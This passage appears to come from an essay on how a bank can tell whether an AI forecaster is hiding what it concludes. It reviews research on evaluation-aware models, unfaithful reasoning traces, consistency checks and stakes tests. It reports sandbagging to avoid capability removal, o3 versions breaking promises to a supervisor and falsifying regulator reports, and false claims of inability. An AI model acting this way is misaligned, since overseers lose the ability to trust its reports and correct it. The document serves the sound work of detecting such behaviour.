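A bank can adapt this design. Li and colleagues' informed model had seen the outcomes, but the bank wants to know what a forecaster would conclude from the warning signs alone, so it should use models released before the default and switch off their search tools. The bank gives half of the models the saved prompt and the other half the same prompt without the two warnings. If the first group gives clearly higher probabilities, the documents supported a forecast above 4%.

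The bank should include suppliers that survived despite similar warnings. Otherwise, a model that gives every supplier a high chance of failure will look well informed. The bank would also need about 55 questions to detect an average gap of 0.068 with reasonable confidence, if two models' scores on the same question typically differed by 0.25 in either direction. The same check on the bank's own model, with one document removed, belongs with the prompt experiments in the next section.

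### Why exposure is not knowledge

A model may have read a fact in training and still be unable to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction ("Which band played its first show at this club?" instead of "Where did this band play its first show?").

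GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning. Obscure facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% for the most-visited pages. News about a mid-sized supplier is likely to be obscure in this sense.

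In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token made the answers worse. But the hint gives away part of the answer, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model appears to know something. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models know about Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. Most models that knew about the reform gave the old answer by default when asked about a place, so they would look out of date unless the question named the reform. An overseer who asks only "What do you know about this supplier?" can therefore mistake a default answer for ignorance.

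### Facts that a model fails to combine

A model that can recall two facts separately may still not draw the conclusion that follows from them. Balesni and colleagues trained four models on invented facts, such as who a character's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts but did no better than chance when asked directly for the birthplace of the character's spouse. They usually succeeded when they could write out the steps. They could also answer directly if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt.

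Real facts give similar results. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with reasoning switched off. The models combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, although they had memorized every fact involved. When the prompt contained both facts, they combined them every time. They combined chains of four facts from memory at most 12% of the time.

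Models can still fail when the prompt contains everything they need. Given a list of links in a network of 50 to 60 points, the same models correctly named a point exactly two steps from a given one only 9–40% of the time. A long research file with many companies, lenders and contracts may be more like this network than a short chain of facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch to find out why this happens. The early layers of the model, which process the text first, correctly identified the linking item, such as the spouse. The later layers then had to look up the second fact. But for facts the model had only seen on their own, the later layers had mostly learned to output an answer that the early layers had already found. Running the text through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, which suggests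 that the model already contained the knowledge it needed.

Newer models are better at answering two-step questions without written reasoning. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The Gemini figure may be too high, because the model's reasoning can't be fully switched off and it may have done some hidden reasoning.

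Most forecasters write out their reasoning, which should make such failures less common. It won't eliminate them, because the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied often reached its answer before it began to reason. A forecast also requires judging how much two facts matter together, which is harder than looking up a birthplace.

### The supplier's records

In the supplier case, the retrieval log lists both the registry filing and the trade-press report. The saved prompt determines how much that means.

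| What the records contain | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|
| Links to both documents, but no saved text | Both were within reach, but nobody can tell what the forecasting model read |
| A saved prompt with neither fact | The search or the summaries lost them, so ignorance is the likely cause |
| A saved prompt with the filing but not the lost contract | The model had half of the warning, and the 4% may have been reasonable |
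| A saved prompt with both facts | The model wasn't ignorant of them, but it may have judged them fairly, failed to connect them or withheld its conclusion |

In the last case, the bank can give the same prompt to ten comparable models. If six of them output a much higher probability with the two facts than without them, the bank might estimate a 60% chance that its own model also connected the facts. If the bank is 95% sure that the saved prompt is complete, the chance that its model connected the facts is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%.

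This rate is the p in the previous section's disclosure formula. With this value, withholding would explain 34% of such low forecasts if every informed system withheld whenever it stood to gain. But ten models are a small sample, so the true rate at which comparable models make the connection could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the share due to withholding anywhere from 13% to 59%.

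## Changing the evidence or the stakes in the prompt

A bank that has the saved prompt can change one thing in it, rerun the forecaster, and see whether the probability changes. Researchers call this counterfactual prompting. Removing or adding a document tests what the forecast depends on. Changing the stated consequences of a high or low answer tests whether those consequences affect the forecast. Both tests require the version of the model that made the original forecast.

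### Removing a document

Suppose the bank deletes the registry filing and the trade-press report from the saved prompt, and the forecast stays at 4%. The two documents then had no effect on the stated number, and the model could have either failed to connect them or withheld its conclusion. If the forecast drops to 1%, the documents had raised it, and the bank can check whether the model's reasoning trace mentioned them.

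Sarfati and colleagues ran this test on a large scale with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. It answered open-ended questions, such as which court would hold a hearing, and stated the probability that its answer was right. It was much more accurate when the retrieved articles contained the answer, but questions whose answers are already in the news are probably easier, so we can't tell how much of the difference the articles caused.

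The researchers therefore removed one article at a time. The 354 questions yielded 1,303 pairs of prompts that differed by a single article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. In 460 pairs, removing the article moved the average by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning trace changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt. Across all the pairs, the rank correlation between the shift in probability and the amount of change in the trace was only 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Someone who read only the traces would often have misjudged which articles mattered.

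Both measurements are rough, however. The researchers compared traces by their words and character sequences, which can miss a short but decisive change. Three runs is also a small sample. If the stated probability typically varied by six or seven points from run to run, chance alone would move about a third of the averages by more than five points, which is close to the share that moved. Some of the 107 silent cases may therefore be noise. A bank with one forecast to explain could run each version 50 times, which would narrow the uncertainty to about 2.5 points either way.

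Removal also works poorly on very low forecasts, because a forecast of 4% can hardly fall. The bank can learn more by adding evidence.

### Adding a document

Sarfati and colleagues also inserted false articles. For each of 489 questions, another model, Claude Sonnet, wrote one misleading article, and a judge model checked whether the forecaster's trace cited it. The forecaster accepted the false article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On only 12 questions (2.5%), it accepted the article without mentioning it in any of the three runs.

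The model thus seems much more open about added evidence than about removed evidence. But the two tests measured openness differently, and the model counted as open on a question if even one of the three runs cited the false article. A false article that points to one answer may also be easier to mention than a real one that slightly shifts the odds.

The more worrying result for a bank is that the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence. If the bank adds a third warning about the supplier and the forecast jumps to 40%, the jump shows that the model responds to new documents, but not that it was withholding anything when it forecast 4%. The bank should also try adding an irrelevant document of the same length and a similar warning about a different company. If those raise the forecast too, the content of the warning doesn't explain the jump.

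### What the model registers but leaves out

The same team found that when it removed or inserted an article, its probe's estimate tended to move with the model's stated probability. The rank correlation between the two shifts was 0.57, and they went in the same direction in 84% of all cases and in 78.5% of the 107 silent removals. The 0.57 is not exactly comparable with the 0.22 for the written reasoning, because it also covers the insertions, where the model was mostly open.

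Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe to predict correct answers, not lies, so their name for it, a lie detector, is too strong. In the silent cases, the model left the effect out of its explanation but still changed its final probability, so anyone who compared the two forecasts would have seen it. A bank that suspects withholding worries instead that the model's internal estimate rose and the stated number did not, and the experiment contains no clear case of that.

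The probe's better calibration bears more directly on this worry, and the team found it in other models too. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.054 for a probe and 0.287 for stated confidence in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 and 0.255 in the larger GLM-4.5-Air. A probe doesn't always do better, though. On mathematics questions, with a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, statistically correcting the stated confidence left a slightly smaller gap than the probe did (0.125 against 0.143).

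The team tested the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B by forcing it to answer with an empty reasoning trace. These forced answers were only 1.9 percentage points less accurate than its answers after reasoning. When a forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the other answers the model had considered likely. Reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong forced answers and led to the same wrong answer in 72% of cases. The team concludes that the confident errors were due to genuine ignorance.

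This is good evidence against the idea that the model usually had the right answer and dropped it while reasoning. It is weaker evidence against a suppressed answer, because training that stops a model from giving an answer may also make that answer look unlikely in a forced reply. A bank can use the method as a quick first check. If the supplier forecast is 15% when the model answers at once and 4% after it reasons, the bank should read the reasoning trace to see what lowered the forecast.

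The study shows that a forecaster's account of its reasoning can be unfaithful, but not that the unfaithfulness is intentional. In the standard forecasting prompt, the researchers told the model that the Brier score would determine its reward, which favours honest probabilities, and they never varied what the model stood to gain from its answer.

### How far a forecast should move

Some models react too little to almost all new information, so a forecast that barely changes after a serious warning may not be a sign of withholding. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested six small models on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Each model forecast the event with and without the news, and the researchers compared the difference with how much the Metaculus community's forecast changed over the same period.

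The models' shifts were generally too small and often went the wrong way. The best model's stated probability moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or unchanged) only 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the best result was 49%. A model can therefore recognise a warning better than its probabilities suggest. The two larger reasoning models agreed with the community slightly less when they were also given all the earlier news.

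These results probably exaggerate the problem for current systems. The largest of the six models had eight billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model of late 2026. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides small changes. The researchers chose each news item by its similarity to a forecaster's comment, so some items may have had little to do with the change in the community's forecast.

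A bank can measure its own model instead of relying on such general figures. It could take 50 other suppliers, add a warning of similar strength to each prompt and record how far the forecasts rise. Suppose the forecast for the failed supplier rises by one point. If the other forecasts typically rise by 12 points, the difference needs explaining. If they typically rise by two, the model responds weakly to warnings in general, and withholding is a less likely explanation.

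### Asking the model what its forecast depends on

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models are bad at naming the considerations their own forecasts depend on, which forecasters call cruxes. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which repeated forecasts by the same model disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Asking a model for its cruxes is therefore unreliable, though it would be much easier than changing the prompt.

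For 59 college basketball games, the researchers had a model write nine forecasts per game from a fixed set of scouting reports. They compared every pair of forecasts to find the cruxes, the factual questions on which the two took opposite sides. Separately, the model read the same reports and predicted what the cruxes would be. The researchers then grouped questions that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and an actual one, compared with 39.2% when they randomly reshuffled the predicted and actual labels. On 15 Metaculus questions, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after reshuffling.

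The model did worse than chance because its predictions were mostly about different things from its actual disagreements. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, a model predicted that the airline's cash and borrowing capacity would be decisive, but one point on which the forecasts split was a bankruptcy-risk score computed from the company's accounts. In the Metaculus test, the model making the predictions had not seen the web pages that the forecasters found, which partly explains its poor result, but in the basketball test it had all the reports. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap in the basketball test by about a third.

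Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed most of them in the basketball test. A bank that wants to know what its forecaster is unsure about should therefore compare many runs. But comparing runs cannot reveal a warning that the system suppresses every time, because a fact that every run treats the same way never counts as a crux. The bank has to change the warning to find out whether it affects the forecast.

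Models are not much better at naming what would change other people's minds. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market. For each one, a model had to propose a smaller question that would be settled within a 30-day window and would shift the market's view of the main one. The researchers scored it by comparing the market's average probability in the 24 hours before the smaller question was settled (p) with the average in the 24 hours after (p′):

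score = p′ · log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The score is zero if the market doesn't move and grows with the size of the move. Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model averaged 0.016 bits, while choosing a moment at random averaged 0.007. A single move from 50% to between 57% and 58% would score 0.016, and a move from 50% to 55% would score 0.007. More capable models did better, but only narrowly beat the random baseline. Other news on the same day can also move a market, which adds noise to the scores.

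If a model's explanation of its 4% forecast omits the registry filing, the bank can't infer much from the omission. Models often lack accurate information about what their forecasts depend on, so an honest model would often give an incomplete explanation too.

### Changing the stakes

To test for strategic withholding, the bank keeps the evidence fixed and changes the consequences the system expects from its answer. Suppose the original prompt included a rule that the bank would replace any system that gave a supplier a high chance of default. The bank deletes the rule but keeps both documents, and the forecast rises from 4% to 22%.

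The stakes may not explain that 18-point difference, because the rule might make the model more cautious about high numbers of any kind. The bank therefore also needs control questions that the rule doesn't cover, such as whether a shipment will arrive late. It asks them with and without the same text about replacement.

| | Neutral prompt | A high default forecast gets the system replaced | Change |
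|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's default | 22% | 4% | −18 points |
| Control questions | 30% | 29% | −1 point |
| Left to explain | | | −17 points |

The bank first has to rule out chance variation. If individual answers typically vary by ten points and the bank runs each of the four versions 20 times, the margin of error on the 17-point gap is about plus or minus nine points, so the gap would be real for this supplier and this wording. To learn whether the system generally behaves this way, the bank would have to repeat the test with dozens of suppliers, including some that survived, and with several wordings of the rule.

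Percentage points can mislead when forecasts are close to zero, and comparing odds avoids this. If the neutral forecast had been 3%, even a strong effect could have lowered it by at most three points, and the bank might have missed it. The fall from 22% to 4% cuts the odds of default by a factor of 6.8, while the fall in the controls cuts their odds by a factor of only 1.05.

Two further versions of the prompt make the result easier to interpret. In one, the bank will replace any system that gives a *low* number, so a system that responds to the incentive should raise its forecast. In the other, the bank will replace the system whatever it answers. If the forecast still falls, the cause is the mention of replacement rather than the incentive.

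Apollo Research ran this kind of test in 2024. It let several models learn that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of some of their abilities, and some of them then scored lower. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how often current systems do it.

### Other reasons the number might move

A 17-point gap has at least three explanations apart from strategic withholding. One is sensitivity to wording. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this sensitivity can be. The researchers asked models to write short programs. The prompt said that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, preferred one coding style and that users or the company's leadership preferred the opposite style. The researchers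 then swapped the preferences and measured how far the model followed the grader.

With one arrangement of the prompt, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two match-ups. Adding one line that labelled the task a "subtle bug" shifted the results to 9 and 5 points against the grader. The results also depended on whether the preferences appeared in the user's message or the developer's instructions, and the effect ran in opposite directions for GPT-5.5 and versions of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. A bank that used only one wording could have supported either conclusion about the same model.

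The model may also recognise the test. In some of the traces Højmark and colleagues collected, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and deliberately chose the other side. A forecaster that recognises a stakes test might give the same number under both framings, then distort its forecasts when the stakes are real. Finding no difference between the framings is therefore weak evidence of honesty. A trace that discusses the test can reveal that the model recognised it, but training can teach a model to keep such thoughts out of its trace. Probes can sometimes detect recognition that the trace leaves out.

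An overseer with black-box access can check whether a model recognizes tests by asking each question in two styles. The formal version reads like an exam question, and the casual one like a hurried message from a colleague ("are these guys going to make it to spring?"). A model that holds back only when it thinks it is being tested should do worse on the formal version. Style can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to withholding, so the overseer needs to measure the same gap on questions where the model has no reason to hold back. The overseer also needs to count refusals separately, because leaving them out can hide cases of withholding.

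Paired questions easily expose a model instructed to fail anything that looks like a test. A model that learned during training to hold back could be harder to catch, especially if it also recognises the casual questions as part of a test.

The remaining explanation, honest updating, is the easiest to overlook. The model might infer from a rule that punishes high forecasts that the bank has investigated its suppliers and found most alarms to be false, in which case a lower forecast is reasonable. To separate honest updating from a response to the incentive, the bank can tell the model that the rule applies only to a different system. The model then has the same information about the bank but nothing at stake. If its forecast still falls from 22% to 4%, the incentive is not the cause. The bank could also state that it chose the rule at random, so that the rule is not evidence about its suppliers.

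### Changing beliefs through training

Højmark and colleagues concluded that stating the stakes in the prompt can detect whether a model follows its grader, but can't reliably measure how strongly. The prompt didn't consistently rank an early and a late version of o3, although the researchers expected the late one to follow the grader more. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training.

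Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a short account of the method. The researchers train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The researchers then give both copies the same task, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and calculate

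gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and leadership opposes it) − (rate when leadership wants it and the grader rewards the opposite)

A positive gap means the model's answers favour the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

The experiment includes a second party because a model can reasonably infer what one party wants from information about another. In early trials, the researchers changed the belief about one party at a time, and the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. The traces showed that this kind of inference was the reason. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the invented documents that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Setting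 two parties directly against each other rules out this inference.

The team applied the method to several versions of o3 saved during one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

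On coding style, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. Better absorption of the documents by later versions does not seem to explain this difference, because it should have affected both. The researchers also tested other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the growth.

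To validate the method, they trained models to please different parties and checked whether it identified the right party for each. On short programming tasks, it did so every time. On three of four sets of tasks, however, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the same model without that training. For a second cheating model, the gap rose much less, from 2 to 15 points.

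This is the best evidence so far that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards. But it comes from a single training run of one model family, before safety training, and none of the tasks involved forecasting. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result near zero on a new model could just mean that the training failed to instil the belief.

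A bank that rents its model usually can't do any of this, but one that runs an open model could adapt the design. It would train one copy on documents in which the grader rewards forecasters for raising few alarms and the bank's managers want many, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Both copies would then forecast the same suppliers. The documents would have to avoid any hint about how often suppliers default, because otherwise a difference between the copies could again come from honest updating on that hint.

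### When a model says it can't

A model sometimes withholds an answer by claiming that it can't give one. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a short 2025 report, describes how a model's claims about its own abilities changed with the subject. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things with text characters. They told it that they were asking only about ability and that it didn't have to draw anything. The model said it could draw a cat, a mango or two friends, but when asked about a bomb, tear gas or death, it said it had no such ability at all.

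The skill is the same for every subject, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. About three-quarters of the pairs the researchers tried split this way, and they found none that split the opposite way. The effect depended on the wording of the question, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show it for drawings.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when asked to search the software site GitHub. It listed projects about delicious fish but said that it couldn't search for rotten fish. The refusal was accurate, because the model had no internet access. It had interpreted "search" more generously in the request about delicious fish.

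Anthropic chose the examples selectively and makes no claim about how common the behaviour is or what causes it. The models are also several generations old. The prompts gave the models no reason to expect any particular consequence, so a habit learned in training could explain the pattern just as well as a strategy could.

Even without access to the model's internals, the design can still show that "I can't" is false. Suppose the bank's forecaster answers that it can't assess the failed supplier's finances. The bank can ask for the same assessment of a healthy supplier, with the same kinds of documents in the prompt. If the model readily provides it, the bank should treat the first answer as a refusal, then check whether the model also declines to assess other struggling companies.

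## Checking a forecast against the system's other answers

A system that understates one probability must also adjust its answers to many related questions to stay consistent. If it estimates a 20% chance that a supplier will default but reports 4%, its answers about the supplier's customers, lender and cash may still fit the 20%. A bank can ask those questions with only black-box access, before anyone knows the outcome. Inconsistent answers don't prove withholding, however, because honest forecasters also contradict themselves, often badly.

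### Checks from the rules of probability

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten rules of probability into tests. They put each question to the forecaster separately and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. Five of the ten tests apply most directly to a bank's problem.

| Check | Rule | In the supplier case |
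|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 4% for default requires 96% for no default |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | "Will it default?" and "Will it fail to pay its debts when due?" |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it cannot be the more likely of the two | Default within three months cannot be likelier than default within six |
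| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% for losing the main customer, and 40% for default in that case, require 20% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | With 5% for default if the customer stays, the overall chance of default must be 22.5% |

To compare contradictions of different kinds, the researchers calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning against the forecaster. Suppose it gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The two add up to 110%, so someone who bets against both comes out ahead whatever happens. In the researchers' version, the bettor moves a stated probability from p to p′ and earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure, V, is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event with stated probability a, whose opposite has stated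 probability b, it is

V = −2 · log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor does best by moving them to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about 0.01 whatever the outcome. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001, so small inconsistencies hardly matter.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%, where most of a bank's default forecasts lie. A system that gives 4% to default and 90% to survival scores 0.015 and fails, although its total is six points short of 100%. A system that gives 50% and 56% is also six points off, but it scores 0.004 and passes.

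### The supplier's implied probability

The bank now asks its forecaster three more questions in separate sessions, with the same documents in each prompt. The system gives a 50% chance that the supplier loses its main customer. It puts default at 40% if that happens and at 5% if it doesn't. Together these answers imply

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

The direct forecast was 4%. On the arbitrage measure, the four answers score about 0.087, nearly nine times the threshold for failure.

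Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap between the implied and the stated probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that its developers ran five times on each of 50 prediction-market questions. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, forecasts on the same question had an average standard deviation of 4.1 points. If each of the bank's four answers varied independently by that much, the gap would have a standard deviation of about five points, but the actual gap is 18.5 points.

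The questions may not match. If the customer question covers a year and the default question covers six months, the four answers don't have to fit together, so the bank needs to use the same dates and the same definition of default in every question.

Even if the questions match, the gap could arise because the model failed to connect relevant information. The question about default after losing the main customer includes a step the model may have missed when it forecast 4%.

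### How often honest forecasters contradict themselves

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a good reasoning model at the time that newer models have long since replaced. It failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% on questions made from news articles. On expected evidence, the check that the supplier failed, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 on average, and the supplier's 0.087 is only about twice that. Across all the forecasters in the study, scores on this check barely correlated with accuracy (0.20 and −0.11 with the Brier score), so failing it isn't a clear sign of a poor forecaster.

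Later models do better on easy consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models of that year scored very well on two of these, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of events where each implies the next. But contradictions remain common in harder settings.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and had it forecast events and their opposites. Each pair of probabilities should add up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error was about 22 points. It was 28 points on prediction-market questions and 13 on questions built from data series such as economic statistics. The prompt told the model that it would be evaluated on accuracy, which gave it no reason to distort its answers. When the researchers split an event into several exclusive outcomes, the root-mean-square error in the total rose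 to about 47 points. Averaging ten runs per question roughly halved the contradictions, so part of them was noise.

In the newest results, the baseline depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model read a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping ranges of the next day's return. The researchers then calculated the smallest correction that would make all 14 probabilities consistent. On average, this meant shifting each probability by at most 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and at most 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

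In a closer examination of gpt-oss-120b, irrelevant remarks made the model much less consistent. The two with the largest effect, "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a guess of 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting, increased its inconsistency up to about tenfold. Adding the company's name, a real news headline or a mention of the requester's morning coffee also had an effect. Noise between runs explained little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. If a bank words its four supplier prompts differently, the wording could create the gap the bank is looking for.

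A model's errors can also lean consistently in one direction without any intent to mislead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" and averaged the two estimates. This improved calibration for four of the five, and the paper interprets this as a sign that models lean towards "yes". A model with that bias would give too high a probability to "yes" for both "Will it default?" and "Will it survive?", so the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

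The bank therefore needs a baseline from its own model, using the same prompts. It could ask the model the same four questions about 50 comparable suppliers whose forecasts the bank has no reason to doubt and whose files contain similar warnings. Suppose the implied probability exceeds the stated one by six points on average, with a standard deviation of seven. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one honest case in 27 would have a gap at least as large as the failed supplier's 18.5 points. With a standard deviation of three, hardly any would, and the supplier's gap would need another explanation. The bank could then test whether the gap shrinks when a high forecast no longer has consequences.

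Evaluators can't carry a baseline over from one version of a model to the next. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the same checks before and after researchers trained a small model to forecast. The model's average score on the arbitrage measure improved by 15% overall, but its score on negation worsened from 0.043 to 0.063.

### Seeing which answer gives way

Andrews and Sarkar found that asking gpt-oss-120b for all 14 probabilities in a single prompt removed nearly all the contradictions. The model could apparently give consistent answers when the questions came together.

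The bank could therefore also put the four supplier questions in one prompt and see which answers change. A model that had only failed to connect its answers should raise its forecast from 4% towards 22.5%. If the model instead keeps the 4% and cuts the chance of losing the customer from 50% to 10%, it is fitting its other answers to the low forecast. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model known to be withholding, and an honest model might also fit its later answers to its first one. The bank should therefore vary the order of the questions and run the same test on its comparison suppliers.

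### Withholding without a contradiction

A system can also pass every check while withholding. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that the supplier loses its main customer, a 13% chance of default if that happens and a 3% chance if it doesn't. These answers imply exactly a 4% chance of default, so a forecast of 4% would look consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that even a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that models can underperform on purpose without leaving any sign in their outputs or reasoning.

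To keep its answers consistent, the system still has to extend the falsehood to questions that the bank can check in other ways. The log contains a report that the main customer has moved a contract elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure. Ten comparable models might put the figure near 50%. The customer may also leave before the supplier defaults, which would give the bank an early outcome to score. Each further question about the lender, the unpaid invoices or late wages gives the system another answer to distort so that it fits the others. If the bank asks these questions in separate sessions and the system keeps no memory between them, the system can't look up what it said before.

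*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that developers can train models to be more consistent. Developers can also correct the forecasts afterwards. The simplest correction replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest set that satisfies the rules. Yuan and colleagues give the example of forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. The correction sets both to 45%. On their test questions, it removed every contradiction it was designed to fix but improved the Brier score by only about 3%. Asking an untrained language model to reconcile the answers also removed all the contradictions, but it made the forecasts 4% worse.

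Their own method works better. A second model reads the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revises the forecasts together. This cut contradictions by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the second model saw the forecasts without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from evidence that the forecaster had found for one question but not used for another.

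This helps users but makes auditing harder. If a vendor reconciles related answers before the bank sees them, a gap between 4% and 22.5% disappears, and the bank can't tell whether the system missed the connection or suppressed it. The bank should ask the vendor for the raw answers. It can also use checks the vendor didn't train the system on. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy one or two consistency rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but didn't reliably improve on the others or forecast better.

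### Secrets that show in unrelated text

A system that guards its answers about a supplier may be less careful in its other answers. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

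No story contained its secret word, but the words still affected the stories. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The reader picked the right story 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Opus and 64 to 78% for three other models. Its accuracy was slightly below chance for GPT-5.4 (42%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). Below-chance accuracy also shows that the secret affected the text, though these two effects were small.

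A stricter instruction to avoid every theme connected with the secret made most models overcompensate. One with the secret "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. The reader now chose the wrong story most of the time. For GPT-5.4 it was right in only 9% of trials, so someone who knew about the avoidance could have reversed its choices and been right in 91%. This is harder to exploit without knowing in advance whether a model's story will reflect its secret or avoid it. When the researchers told readers to look for topics that a story conspicuously avoided, accuracy rose above chance for only two of the six models tested.

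The leak was also much weaker when the reader had no candidate word. With up to 20 guesses, readers named the exact secret in 45 of 210 trials, and in only two of 210 when the writer was actively hiding it. The leak also depended on how freely the model could write. Jokes of about a dozen words revealed nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays revealed the secret for only one of the five models tested. A probability with a short justification allows even less freedom than an essay, so the bank would have to ask for a story.

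It isn't clear what the bank would learn from the story. Holtzman and West put the secret in the prompt, so their test detects something the model has read, which the bank can already check in its saved prompt. The bank needs to know whether stories also reveal conclusions that a model reaches by itself, and the experiment didn't test that.

### Why a different test found nothing

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, also looked for concealment in stories, but with much worse results on large models. They used either a prompt instruction or extra training to make models hide what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They then had these models and the honest originals write stories unrelated to the topic, and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.

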